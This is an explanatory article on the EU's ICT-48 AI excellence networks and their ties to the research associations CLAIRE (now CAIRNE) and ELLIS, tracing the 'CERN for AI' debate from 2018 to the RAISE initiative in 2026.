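# The ICT-48 AI excellence networks and their ties to CLAIRE and ELLIS

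## What are CLAIRE, ELLIS and the ICT-48 networks?

CLAIRE and ELLIS are two associations of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in Europe. Both grew out of open letters from 2018 and wanted governments to fund a large European AI laboratory, though each had a different laboratory in mind. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, covers every branch of AI. Since 2024 it has called itself CAIRNE. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, concentrates on machine learning, in which programs learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules.

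ICT-48 was a call for proposals from the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. In 2020 the Commission chose five projects and gave them about €50 million in total. Four were networks of research centres, and the fifth, VISION, coordinated them. CLAIRE and ELLIS were involved in much of the work the Commission funded.

### The two associations

ELLIS is eight weeks older than CLAIRE. Machine learning researchers published its founding letter on 24 April 2018, and Nature's *Europe’s AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018) reported that the letter had almost 200 authors. The organisers announced the association itself in Montreal on 6 December. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Top European Machine Learning Scientists Join Forces to Establish European Excellence Network* (2018) described plans for a research network,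 a PhD programme across Europe and a point of contact for industry. Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-founder who works at that institute in Tübingen, was the first president. Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen succeeded him in 2025.

DFKI's *CAIRNE* names CLAIRE's founders as Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University; Morten Irgens, vice rector of Oslo Metropolitan University; and Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They launched it on 18 June 2018 with a vision document signed by 600 senior researchers and other backers. *CAIRNE* lists three events that prompted the launch: a pledge by 25 European countries on 10 April to work together on AI, the Commission's first AI strategy two weeks later, and the ELLIS letter. CLAIRE became a non-profit association under Belgian law only on 31 January 2020,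 so the association did not legally exist when ICT-48 proposals were due eleven weeks earlier.

CLAIRE and ELLIS admit people in different ways. CLAIRE's founders wanted as many signatures as they could get, and TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, passed on their invitation to everyone who supported the initiative. According to CAIRNE's *Research Network*, a laboratory that wants to join the research network today must belong to a non-profit organisation, do AI research and publish it regularly, and have its own website. Companies have a separate network.

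According to ELLIS's *Fellows List*, the association may appoint "high-caliber scientists" as Fellows or Scholars through one of its research programmes or sites. The signatories of the 2018 letter had wanted panels of researchers from other countries to judge each candidate, to keep standards consistent and national politics out of the selection.

Both have grown a good deal. In November 2026, ELLIS's *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence* listed more than 2,300 members, 701 of them Fellows or Scholars, at 52 sites in 21 countries. Its *Annual Report 2025* gave 1,942 members, 561 Fellows and Scholars, and 17 countries. Most sites are groups of existing local institutions, but by the end of 2025 ELLIS also had two new institutes, one in Tübingen and one in Finland. CAIRNE counts over 500 research groups and institutions, with more than 27,000 employees in 39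 countries, and over 4,000 individual supporters.

These figures for CAIRNE and ELLIS aren't really comparable. CAIRNE's 27,000 includes everyone who works at a group that joined, whether or not they have anything to do with the association, while ELLIS's 2,300 are individual members.

CLAIRE had used its acronym for five years when it learned that someone held a trademark on it. The association, now called CAIRNE, reports that a legal challenge followed. On its lawyers' advice, it changed the acronym but kept its full name. L3S, a member research centre in Hanover, dates the change to 1 October 2024.

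### The worry in 2018

In the open letter, ELLIS (2018) wrote that Europe was losing its scientists. Many of the best laboratories and PhD places were in North America, according to the letter, and China and North America were investing far more than Europe. Companies had also begun to do much of the basic research, and they offered considerable freedom and higher salaries than universities could pay. The leading companies were mostly American. Europe still had a few top machine learning centres, but US companies were continuously trying to recruit "virtually all of the top people" in them.

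The signatories saw "no shortage of funding for AI research", but thought Europe lacked posts that a leading scientist would take over an offer from California. They could think of only a few kinds, such as a directorship at a Max Planck institute or a full professorship at ETH, the technical university in Zurich. They were less hostile to the American companies than the talk of a brain drain suggests. They conceded that a company laboratory in a European city competes for local talent, but said it also makes the city more attractive to students and trains people who go on to found start-ups.

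The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared the plan with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments created after the Second World War partly to bring physicists back from the United States. People continued to use the comparison. But the evidence for a brain drain in AI was weaker than the alarm suggested. The signatories gave no count of departures, and companies' attempts to recruit researchers don't show that those researchers left.

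CLAIRE's founders were concerned from the start with how public money for AI would be spent. The European Commission had just published plans to put about €20 billion into AI research and innovation. DFKI quoted Slusallek as calling this investment enormously important for Europe and adding, "But let us be smart about how we use it." He wanted it to go to "all areas of artificial intelligence, across all of Europe". According to TU Delft, CLAIRE aimed to unite the AI community and to guide the EU and national governments in distributing their research funds.

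The Commission shared this second concern. Its text for the ICT-48 call, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, is on CORDIS, its public database of EU research projects. The text acknowledged that Europe had many leading research centres but found that "efforts are scattered". Laboratories duplicated each other's work, and few were large enough to compete internationally. The Commission proposed joining the best teams together, which would also make Europe more attractive to scientists. The call thus addressed both concerns and borrowed from both remedies. "Leading figures" from major centres were to drive each network, much as ELLIS would have wished, and the networks were then to spread what they learned to all the AI laboratories in Europe, which is closer to CLAIRE's approach.

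### What the Commission asked for

ICT-48 was a call under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. It opened on 9 July 2019 and closed on 13 November, with €48 million for research networks and €2 million for coordination, according to the French Ministry of Education's *Horizon 2020*. The Commission planned to select up to four networks and suggested a grant of up to €12 million for each, though applicants could ask for other amounts.

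A network of excellence, in this setting, is a consortium of research centres in several countries that agree to work on a common programme. The Commission paid for the four networks through the kind of grant it calls a research and innovation action, so the money could go into research itself. In return it wanted a long list of things:

- a common research agenda built on a major scientific or technological challenge, with a roadmap, targets and practical use cases to show progress;
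- joint projects and exchanges between the member laboratories;
- PhD and postdoctoral programmes shared with industry, in the hope of keeping researchers in Europe after their doctorates;
- industrial research teams inside the network, and internships in companies for academic staff at every level;
- ways to reach laboratories outside the consortium, for which a network could pass on up to 20% of its grant to others.

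The networks also had to put their tools and algorithms on the AI-on-demand platform, a website where researchers and companies in Europe can share AI resources. BayFOR's *AI Excellence in Europe* (2019) notes that the Commission had already spent €20 million on AI4EU, the project that set up the platform. The Commission now wanted the platform to be the "backbone" of the networks and a single place for everybody else to find AI resources.

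Applicants had to show that they already had access to the data, computing power, robots and support staff that their research would need. The Commission was paying laboratories to work together with what they had. It called the result a "virtual laboratory", although people had spent 2018 asking for a physical one.

The €2 million went to a coordination and support action, a type of EU grant that covers meetings, exchange and publicity but not research. The winner was to keep the networks from duplicating work such as events, calls for small grants and staff exchanges. It was also to help them reach industry and the public, and to work out which AI courses could go into master's degrees in other subjects. CORDIS records the winning applicants' view that coordination between the four networks was "of crucial importance". The applicants had an interest in saying so, but the four consortia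 did need someone to coordinate their overlapping duties towards industry, students and the same platform.

### The five projects

The Commission signed the agreement for HumanE-AI-Net, one of the networks, on 25 June 2020. All five projects started on 1 September. The subjects below are based on AI4Europe's *Europe's Network of AI Excellence Centres*.

| Project | Subject | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
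| AI4Media | AI for the media, and its effects on society and democracy | 1 September 2020 | 31 August 2024 |
| ELISE | Machine learning, as the starting point for AI in general | 1 September 2020 | 31 August 2023, possibly later |
| HumanE-AI-Net | AI that understands people and works alongside them | 1 September 2020 | 31 August 2024 |
| TAILOR | Foundations of trustworthy AI, combining learning, reasoning and optimisation | 1 September 2020 | 31 August 2024 |
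| VISION | Coordination of the four networks | 1 September 2020 | 31 August 2024 |

CORDIS's Polish summary of HumanE-AI-Net's results, *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, gives both dates for the project. The third reporting periods for AI4Media and VISION end on the same day in August 2024, according to CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy* and *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation*. TAILOR's end date comes from *H2020*, by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, one of the project's partners.

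ELISE's end date is less certain. JKU, the partner university in Linz, gives it as 31 August 2023, and the second reporting period in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* ends on the same day. But VISION was also due to finish in August 2023, after 36 months, and it ran for another year. CIIRC CTU's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation* still shows VISION's original end date. ELISE could also have been extended without JKU updating its entry.

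The Commission had invited work on four broad topics: the foundations of AI and trust in it, intelligent robots, perception and interaction with people, and AI "at the edge", which runs on devices themselves rather than in data centres. None of the four winning networks focused mainly on robots or edge devices. The Commission has since funded more networks, including one for robotics, and its *Networks of Excellence* puts total funding at over €100 million across Horizon 2020 and its successor, Horizon Europe.

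HumanE-AI-Net gives the clearest example of a network's day-to-day work. It split its research into small projects, each with a team from several disciplines. One team built a system that shows surgeons images of a pancreatic tumour through augmented-reality glasses while they operate. Another made a chatbot to help migrants deal with officials. TAILOR had a fund for joint projects and long research visits, but the pandemic stopped travel, and TAILOR held no physical project meeting in its first 18 months. By then its members had published more than 100 scientific articles, "more than 14" of which involved two or more partners, according to CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*. That is a modest share for a project meant to get laboratories to work together, but it is an early count from a period when researchers had little chance to meet new colleagues.

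Each partner's share of the funding was also modest. HumanE-AI-Net received €11,996,875 from the EU over four years, or about €3 million a year. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists a coordinator and 59 participants, so each received an average of about €50,000 a year, which might pay for one junior researcher. By comparison, the ELLIS signatories estimated in 2018 that a single site of their laboratory would need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million.

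Each ICT-48 project was a three- or four-year grant agreement between the Commission and a group of institutions, whereas CLAIRE and ELLIS are associations, with members and boards, that last as long as people want them to. The call made no provision for a permanent laboratory, and when a grant ran out the partners had to find other money or stop. Some of what they built has outlasted the grants, such as the yearly conference on human and artificial intelligence that HumanE-AI-Net helped to start in 2022.

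## How did CLAIRE and ELLIS differ over a "CERN for AI"?

The laboratories that CLAIRE and ELLIS proposed in 2018 differed in how many sites they would have, who would work there and how much of AI they would cover. CLAIRE called its plan a "CERN for AI". ELLIS modelled its plan on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which European governments run jointly. Kelly and Wallace (2018) reported in *New artificial intelligence lab aims to keep top minds in Europe* that EMBL had laboratories at six sites.

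### CLAIRE's plan: one hub for visitors

In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek proposed a wide network of laboratories that would agree on the main research questions and work on them together. Some laboratories, in different parts of Europe, would become Centres of Excellence and support the others in their region. One new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub, would have a large computing centre, robotics laboratories and places to test things like self-driving vehicles and farm technology.

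Programmers and technicians would have permanent jobs at the Hub, while scientists would come for a limited time, perhaps on sabbatical. The founders had in mind something like Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for seminars, but with longer stays. In a short summary of the plan, CLAIRE explained that a hub with its own permanent scientists would drain talent from the network's laboratories, whereas visitors would take home what they had learned.

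CLAIRE expected the whole plan to cost about ten times as much as one of the EU's flagship research projects and to run for at least ten years. The flagships had budgets of around €1 billion each, so the plan would cost roughly €10 billion, which CLAIRE described as "in the same ballpark as CERN". The EU, national governments and industry would all contribute.

CLAIRE's founders took from CERN the idea that laboratories in many countries can plan research together and share a central facility. They also wanted a name as well known as CERN's. But they thought AI depended less than particle physics on a single experimental facility, so CLAIRE would be more distributed than CERN. It would also work more closely with companies. The founders deliberately left its legal form and financing open.

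### ELLIS's plan: several institutes with permanent staff

ELLIS was much more definite than CLAIRE about the legal form. It wanted an intergovernmental organisation with laboratories at the best academic sites for machine learning, and it welcomed countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland, the UK and Israel. Each host country would pay €100 million for infrastructure and up to €30 million a year for its own laboratory. ELLIS didn't say how many laboratories it wanted. Five would have cost at most €2 billion over the first decade, far less than CLAIRE's plan, although CLAIRE's figure also included research grants for its whole network.

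The money was mainly a way to attract people. A researcher could join an ELLIS institute straight after a PhD, learn within four years whether the post would become permanent, and rise as far as director. Others could keep a job elsewhere and spend at least a month a year at an institute. ELLIS would do all the hiring. In a position paper written after the ICT-48 results in 2020, ELLIS added that its faculty should be guaranteed a post for life, even if not their full research budget. It hoped to attract scientists from the United States for whom a full professorship at ETH was not enough.

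CLAIRE planned a central site with no permanent researchers, while ELLIS planned a distributed network with permanent researchers at every site. Both wanted to stop the brain drain. ELLIS wanted to create the attractive posts that Europe lacked, but CLAIRE feared that a new employer would take people from Europe's existing laboratories.

The two plans had complementary strengths and weaknesses. An ELLIS institute could easily have hired the best people away from nearby universities, though joint appointments would have reduced the loss. CLAIRE wanted fellowships for researchers at every career stage, but its Hub had no permanent post to offer a professor considering a move to California.

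Neither group had the money to start. When ELLIS launched in December 2018, companies including Amazon, Siemens and DeepMind had pledged support, but Kelly and Wallace found that nobody had announced any funding. ELLIS planned to begin with a few industry-funded PhD positions and fellowships and set up the intergovernmental structure later.

### All of AI or mainly machine learning

CLAIRE's slogan was "all of AI, all of Europe". It wanted to cover machine learning as well as fields such as planning and knowledge representation, in which people write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. Hoos and colleagues accepted that machine learning had driven the recent progress, but they expected future applications to combine several techniques. They also thought people would trust AI only if it could explain itself, which would take more than one branch of the field. CLAIRE wanted to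 involve all of Europe because talent was already scarce and good researchers were working in many countries.

In a note added to its open letter after talks with CLAIRE, ELLIS gave two reasons for staying with machine learning. The letter's signatories believed that learning was the "engine of the ongoing revolution" and the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence. They also used "machine learning" broadly, to include much of computer vision and language processing and parts of robotics. CLAIRE and ELLIS therefore differed less in scope than their names suggest, mostly over logic, planning and similar methods.

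ELLIS was right about what would drive progress. Large language models are a product of machine learning, and by 2023 CLAIRE itself was asking for immediate investment in generative AI. A public laboratory may still have good reason to study other approaches too, since companies already spend heavily on machine learning.

The disagreement over selection had more practical consequences. ELLIS argued that the quality of its individual researchers determines how good a laboratory is, and that only top people attract other top people. It wanted to choose institute locations solely on academic excellence. CLAIRE wanted its centres in "strategic" locations across the continent. A country with decent AI research but no leading machine learning group could hope for a CLAIRE centre, but not for an ELLIS institute. CLAIRE also valued excellence. It wanted to award much of its funding on researchers'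 track records, and cited a German scheme that gave up to €1.25 million based on a five-page proposal.

The argument over scope also concerned the High-Level Expert Group, which advised the Commission on AI. ELLIS complained in its position paper that the group was "biased towards classical rule-based AI", and wanted EU funding partly to secure itself a voice in Brussels. On the day of the group's first meeting, CLAIRE had announced that six of its key supporters were members. This is good evidence that CLAIRE had access, but weak evidence of bias, because the group had 52 members, ELLIS did not say how many of them worked on rule-based AI, and CLAIRE's supporters did not necessarily work on it. Hoos, for example, is a professor of machine learning.

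### The argument over the 2020 White Paper

The Commission brought the disagreement into the open in February 2020 with a White Paper on AI, a document that sets out policy ideas for comment. It said Europe could not go on with its "current fragmented landscape" of research centres, none of which was big enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. It proposed a "lighthouse centre" that would host the best people in the field. The Commission was still choosing the ICT-48 networks at the time.

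Hoos saw the White Paper as endorsing CLAIRE's strategy. He told Times Higher Education (*Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, 2020) that CLAIRE wanted an institute for up to 800 researchers, in addition to its network. He said that to compete with companies like Google, "sometimes you just have to get the right people together".

ELLIS disagreed. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist on its board, said it wanted a "network of excellence" with several laboratories, like EMBL. Daniela Diaconu, its scientific coordinator, objected that people were putting so many different needs under the label of AI that no single organisation could meet them all. This is a fair objection to a laboratory that promises to cover everything, but it is less convincing as an argument for several sites, because ELLIS also wanted a single organisation.

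Times Higher Education noted that member states might fear for their own national AI strategies if the central hub opened elsewhere. Hoos replied that stays at the hub would be temporary. Leading researchers would receive large grants and in return spend part of their time there, without moving away from their home countries.

Hoos's answer addresses the fear of losing researchers, but someone still has to choose a host city, and its country gets the computers, support jobs and prestige. ELLIS's plan made the choice easier because several countries could host sites, although its signatories had expected sites to compete too.

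### From CLAIRE's 2023 statement to von der Leyen's promise

By summer 2023, ChatGPT had made Europe's dependence on American AI much more obvious, and CLAIRE renewed its call. In CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe*, published on 26 June, Hoos, Irgens and others wrote that EU investment in AI had "mostly failed". They blamed the Commission for making many modest grants in the mistaken belief that coordination would turn them into something big.

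That was awkward for Hoos to sign, since he was leading VISION, whose job was coordination. In the same statement, however, CLAIRE asked for long-term money to extend the ICT-48 networks, which it saw as groundwork for a central laboratory, not a substitute for one. CLAIRE also claimed the support of nine EU governments, but none of them had paid for a laboratory.

Four days later the ELLIS board published its own statement. ELLIS's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) put the cost of operating a supercomputer for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at well over €1 billion. The board called for an intergovernmental research organisation with several centres and high-performance computing. CLAIRE and ELLIS had never really disagreed about computing, and in 2018 CLAIRE reported that it and supporters of ELLIS had agreed to push jointly for computing "at Google scale". Five years later they still disagreed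 about whether the organisation needed one main site.

The EU's scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute for AI in science, and Hoos objected that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* includes both positions, along with the advisers' statement that they found no consensus among scientists on the matter.

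Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024 while she was seeking a second term. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, she announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private money. €20 billion of this was for "gigafactories", huge computing centres for training AI models.

ELLIS (2025) welcomed InvestAI as a "pivotal endorsement" of its mission. This was a generous reading, since InvestAI was a plan to buy chips, and ELLIS also pointed out that people produce new ideas and that computers are of little use without them. ELLIS now adopted CLAIRE's comparison to CERN but applied it to its own network, which it described as "ideally positioned to evolve into a CERN or EMBL-like organization for AI".

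### RAISE

The Commission launched the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) calls it a "virtual institute" that will bring together resources for developing AI and for using it in other sciences. According to Science|Business (2025), the Commission intends to keep von der Leyen's promise through RAISE. The core of RAISE was €107 million in calls for proposals, including €30 million for AI models in fields such as materials science and €30 million for a doctoral network. Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission director, said that RAISE would not create a new physical institute.

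Many people at the launch liked the idea but wanted more money and wanted it sooner. Researchers might not receive most of the grants until 2028 or 2029. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes a yearly report on AI, had attended three sessions on RAISE and told Science|Business he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms".

ELLIS supported RAISE and offered its network as "ready-made infrastructure" that RAISE could incorporate (ELLIS, 2025). It was well placed to make the offer because its president, Serge Belongie, chaired the steering committee of the summit where the Commission launched RAISE.

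CLAIRE, by now called CAIRNE, wanted something else. In February 2026 Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argued that the Commission had borrowed the phrase "CERN for AI" and attached it to things that did not resemble CERN. They listed six features that had made CERN successful:

- an international treaty between governments;
- independence from companies, single countries and bodies such as the Commission, with only public funding;
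- a governing council with one scientific and one political delegate from each country;
- large and stable funding that lasts for decades;
- one physical site;
- visiting scientists who return home with what they have learned.

The last of these comes directly from CLAIRE's 2018 plan, but several others are new or go further. In 2018 the founders left the legal form open, expected industry to pay part of the cost and wanted a structure more distributed than CERN's. They now wanted a treaty, only public funding and a single site. CAIRNE has moved closer to ELLIS on the treaty, since ELLIS asked for an intergovernmental organisation from the start, but further from it on the single site.

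Hoos and Irgens have campaigned for their own version of a "CERN for AI" since 2018, so they were unlikely to welcome RAISE. But their description of it is accurate. CFG's *The RAISE Trilemma* likewise describes RAISE as a virtual network with a secretariat to coordinate grants, and concludes that a network alone can't do the work of a full "CERN for AI". CFG, a think tank, also has a stake in the argument, because its advanced AI director, Max Reddel, co-wrote *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (Reddel and Pataki, 2024).

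### The 2026 call for a network of institutes

The part of RAISE closest to the 2018 plans is a pilot for fundamental research on AI itself. In *Apply AI*, the text of the call, the European Commission asks leading AI institutes to form a network that works as a distributed "European AI Institute". Each member must have its own legal structure, dedicated facilities and a significant number of AI research teams, and must prove its excellence against objective criteria. The members are to agree on a five-year research agenda and supervise PhD students and postdocs together. In the first year, they must also invite other laboratories and individual experts to express an interest in working with them.

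The call offered a single grant of €17 million, about €5 million more than an ICT-48 network received, and closed on 15 April 2026. Four consortia applied. European Commission evaluators rejected one proposal as inadmissible and another as ineligible. The other two passed, and each requested roughly the full €17 million. The Commission chose one and put the other on a reserve list. The cut-off for funding was 12.5 points out of 15.

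The Commission has informed the applicants of the result but has not published the winner's name, so it is not publicly known whether members of ELLIS, CAIRNE or both are behind the winning proposal. The grant agreement is due around the middle of December 2026.

As written, the call is much closer to ELLIS's plan. The call is for several institutes in different countries, with strict selection, basic research, shared PhD students and no central site. The invitation to outside laboratories is a small concession to CLAIRE's wish to include everyone. RAISE as a whole is broader than either plan, because much of its money goes to helping biologists, climate scientists and others use AI.

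But RAISE lacks what ELLIS thought would keep scientists in Europe. It has no treaty and no permanent research posts of its own, and its funding comes from EU programmes that the Commission manages. The €107 million announced at the launch is about what ELLIS wanted for the infrastructure of one institute, and about 1% of what CLAIRE had in mind. In October 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reported that the companies Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral were among the first to pledge resources to RAISE, such as computing and access to models.

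RAISE opened what it calls a hub on 15 October 2026. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes it as a single place for researchers to find people, data, computing power and expertise. Unlike the hub CLAIRE proposed, it has no laboratories. The Commission wants to expand RAISE under the next EU research programme, which starts in 2028.

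## Which ICT-48 projects were tied to CLAIRE, and which to ELLIS?

VISION and TAILOR grew out of CLAIRE, and ELISE grew out of ELLIS. CLAIRE counted HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media among its successes because their leaders came from its membership, but both networks began elsewhere.

An association could be tied to a project because the project grew out of its plans, because one of its members led the project, or only because some of its members took part. Taking part is a weak tie for CLAIRE because it had over 350 research groups by March 2020. The counts of CLAIRE members below come from CLAIRE's *Projects & Collaborations*.

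| Project | Origin | Leader | Members taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISION | CLAIRE's aims, and the AI4EU project | Holger Hoos, Leiden University; chair of CLAIRE's board | 31 from CLAIRE; two partners also had links to ELLIS |
| TAILOR | CLAIRE | Fredrik Heintz, Linköping University; on CLAIRE's leadership team | 88 from CLAIRE |
| ELISE | ELLIS | Samuel Kaski, Aalto University | ELLIS's own network; 12 from CLAIRE |
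| HumanE-AI-Net | An earlier EU project, HumanE AI | Paul Lukowicz, DFKI; DFKI is a founding member of CLAIRE | 81 from CLAIRE; some from ELLIS |
| AI4Media | A network of media researchers and companies | Yiannis Kompatsiaris, CERTH; a member of CLAIRE | No count |

### VISION and TAILOR

CORDIS's *Making sure Europe stays at the forefront of AI developments* states that VISION would do its work by "strongly building on the success and organisation of CLAIRE". The same sentence then names AI4EU, the project that set up the AI-on-demand platform.

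CIIRC, the Czech Technical University (CTU) institute that took part, lists the nine partners as Leiden, DFKI, University College Cork, CTU in Prague, the Italian research foundation FBK, the French and Dutch research organisations Inria and TNO, and the companies PwC and Thales. They shared €1,998,910. CLAIRE itself was not a partner, but CORDIS connects six of the nine to it: Leiden, DFKI, FBK, Inria, TNO and CIIRC. CIIRC and Inria also had links to ELLIS, and no partner had links to ELLIS alone.

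The evidence tying TAILOR to CLAIRE is consistent, but it comes mostly from people close to the project, because the official description, CORDIS's *Sistemas de IA fiables, seguros y transparentes*, does not mention CLAIRE. Heintz and Ana Paiva of the University of Lisbon belonged to the leadership teams of both, and Heintz expected TAILOR to start quickly because it could build on CLAIRE's work. *TAILOR*, from the Swiss university of applied sciences ZHAW, calls the project "a proud brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative". TAILOR's research plan also followed CLAIRE's argument for covering all of AI, because it was based on the assumption that no single approach would make AI trustworthy.

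CLAIRE also helped TAILOR find researchers. CNRS's *European IA research is getting organised* reports that Andreas Herzig, a computer scientist in Toulouse, heard about TAILOR through his CLAIRE membership. He joined, hoping to combine deep learning with logical explanations of its results.

### ELISE

According to Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe’s AI excellence*, ELLIS initiated ELISE. Kaski, who directed the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, said the proposal "builds upon the ELLIS organization".

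Like ELLIS, ELISE had PhD and Fellows programmes, and it judged quality by the records of individual scientists. CORDIS's *Making Europe competitive in AI technology* mentions citations and 60 grants that ELISE's supporters held from the European Research Council, which picks individual researchers on merit. ELISE also paid for travel between sites in what ELLIS's *ELISE* calls "the ELISE/ELLIS networks", so some of the Commission's money directly supported exchanges within ELLIS. The project got an extra year, as VISION did, and ended in August 2024.

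Sources give at least four different numbers of partners for ELISE:

- 23 is the number of full partners. ELLIS names them all, from the Max Planck Society to the online retailer Zalando.
- 30 is the total on CORDIS, which lists a coordinator and 29 participants. Seven of the 29, one in Helsinki and six in Italy, are "linked third parties". These are organisations attached to a partner that do some of the work but did not sign the grant agreement. Without them the total is 23 again.
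- 22 appears on the same CLAIRE page as 23. It probably leaves out the coordinator, although one partner also left before the end.
- 105 is the number of organisations on which CORDIS describes ELISE as "built". This seems to be the wider network, including associate partners, who joined in exchanges and could claim back their travel costs.

The 23 full partners are the right number to compare with other consortia.

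### HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media

HumanE-AI-Net continued a smaller EU project called HumanE AI. Jožef Stefan Institute's *HUMANE AI* dates that project from 1 March 2019 to 29 February 2020. Its partners were therefore already working together when ICT-48 proposals were due in November 2019. Their grant to prepare a possible new EU flagship was €999,250, according to Research.fi's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us*.

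CORDIS's *Europe’s humane vision for artificial intelligence* lists 35 participants in HumanE AI besides the coordinator, and 32 of them share a postcode with a participant in HumanE-AI-Net. Two institutions can share a postcode, but with so many matches HumanE-AI-Net must have been largely the HumanE AI consortium with more partners added. Both coordinators were also in Kaiserslautern, and idw's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020) confirms that DFKI led HumanE-AI-Net.

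CORDIS's description of HumanE AI does not mention CLAIRE. In March 2020, CLAIRE named the HumanE AI consortium, alongside ELLIS, as one of the "other important organizations" it kept in contact with. CLAIRE later claimed "an important role in establishing" the HumanE-AI-Net consortium. Both statements can be true, since CLAIRE may well have helped to find the extra partners for a project that others had started.

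AI4Media had the weakest tie. CLAIRE described Kompatsiaris, a researcher at the Greek research centre CERTH, as one of its prominent members, but Kompatsiaris traced the project to "an active network of academics and businesses" working on media convergence and social media. The official description, CORDIS's *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape*, does not mention CLAIRE or ELLIS. It lists a consortium of nine universities, nine research centres and 12 companies, plus 35 associate members. CLAIRE claims no part in founding AI4Media, the only one of the five projects for which CLAIRE gives no count of its members.

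CLAIRE's share of the money depends heavily on whether projects are counted by their leaders' membership or by their origin. CIIRC CTU's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence* gives ELISE's budget as €11.984 million, and HumanE-AI-Net received almost the same. That left roughly €24 million of the €48 million budget for TAILOR and AI4Media. If those two split it evenly, projects led by CLAIRE members received about €38 million and ELISE €12 million. On the same assumption, projects that grew out of CLAIRE received about €14 million, and the remaining €24 million went to the two networks that began elsewhere.

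### The announcements of March 2020

On 16 March, CLAIRE announced in DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"* (2020) that its members had coordinated four of the five winning proposals, a result it called a "resounding success". The announcement described all four but mentioned ELISE only as "one additional network". Hoos welcomed what he called an "official mandate" from the Commission to coordinate the networks.

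The count is correct, but it is weaker evidence of CLAIRE's influence than it looks. In the same announcement, CLAIRE wrote that its supporters "represent the vast majority of Europe's AI community". If so, its members would probably have led most of the winning bids even without CLAIRE's help. Ideal-ist's topic tree, an online map of EU research calls, records 14 proposals for networks, ten of which must have failed. CLAIRE did not say how many of the ten its members led, and without that number nobody can tell whether they did better than other applicants.

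*Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020), published by Hoos's employer, Leiden University, went further and said that three of the four networks "are led by CLAIRE". That is wrong, or at least very loose. Linköping University, DFKI and CERTH led them, and CLAIRE was not a legal entity when the networks applied.

VISION had an "official mandate" in a narrow sense. The Commission chose Hoos's consortium over one rival to coordinate the networks. But the mandate was a grant to nine institutions, worth about 4% of the total, and each network had its own agreement with the Commission. VISION could organise things for them but didn't control their budgets.

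On the ELLIS side, Aalto University said the Commission had selected ELISE "with top scores awarded among all proposals for this round", and took this as proof that machine learning is central to AI research. Aalto didn't give the scores, and the phrase could mean that ELISE came first or that it was among the best. Either way, the evaluators were judging a proposal, so their scores don't establish how important machine learning is. The top scores didn't bring in more money either, as ELISE's budget was slightly smaller than HumanE-AI-Net's grant.

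Aalto named none of the other winners and did not mention CLAIRE. Bernhard Schölkopf, then on the ELLIS board, did congratulate "all of the other selected proposals" and said that "a diversity of approaches is the key". That is slightly at odds with the claim about machine learning.

In its announcement, each association also repeated its view of whom a network is for. Speaking for CLAIRE, Marc Schoenauer of Inria promised that its four projects would draw on excellent researchers across Europe, including those outside the winning bids. Barbara Caputo of the ELLIS board praised a "network of top level AI institutes" as the best way to bring machine learning into European companies.

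### How much the memberships overlapped

The announcements link four projects to CLAIRE and one, ELISE, to ELLIS, but the memberships overlapped. CLAIRE counted 12 of its members among ELISE's 23 partners. CLAIRE also reported that HumanE-AI-Net included ELLIS members, but didn't give a number.

CLAIRE counts 31 members within VISION's nine partners, so it must be counting research groups, and one university can have several. The 12 members it counts in ELISE may therefore come from fewer than 12 of the 23 partners. VISION had about 3.4 CLAIRE members for each partner, TAILOR 1.6, HumanE-AI-Net 1.5 and ELISE 0.5. CLAIRE was therefore present in ELISE, but with only about a third as many members per partner as in TAILOR.

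The participant lists on CORDIS are a better check, since neither association compiled them. They can be matched by postal address against ELLIS's list of names. At least seven of ELISE's 23 partners turn up in another ICT-48 network:

- Oxford and CTU were also in TAILOR.
- Aalto, ETH Zurich and University College London were also in HumanE-AI-Net, as CORDIS shows.
- The University of Amsterdam was also in AI4Media.
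- Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, was in all four networks.

Aalto is the most striking case, because ELISE's own coordinator had been part of HumanE AI since 2019.

However, two projects can share an institution without sharing researchers. Fraunhofer has many institutes, and the one that worked on AI4Media, Fraunhofer IDMT, specialises in media technology. It developed ways to train a common AI model without collecting all the data in one place. Its staff may never have met the Fraunhofer researchers in ELISE.

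CIIRC in Prague worked on both ELISE, the ELLIS project, and VISION, the CLAIRE project. Josef Šivic led its ELISE work, which had a budget of €1.1 million, and Eva Doležalová led its VISION work, which had €261,250. Their colleague Josef Urban praised CLAIRE's vision in the March announcement.

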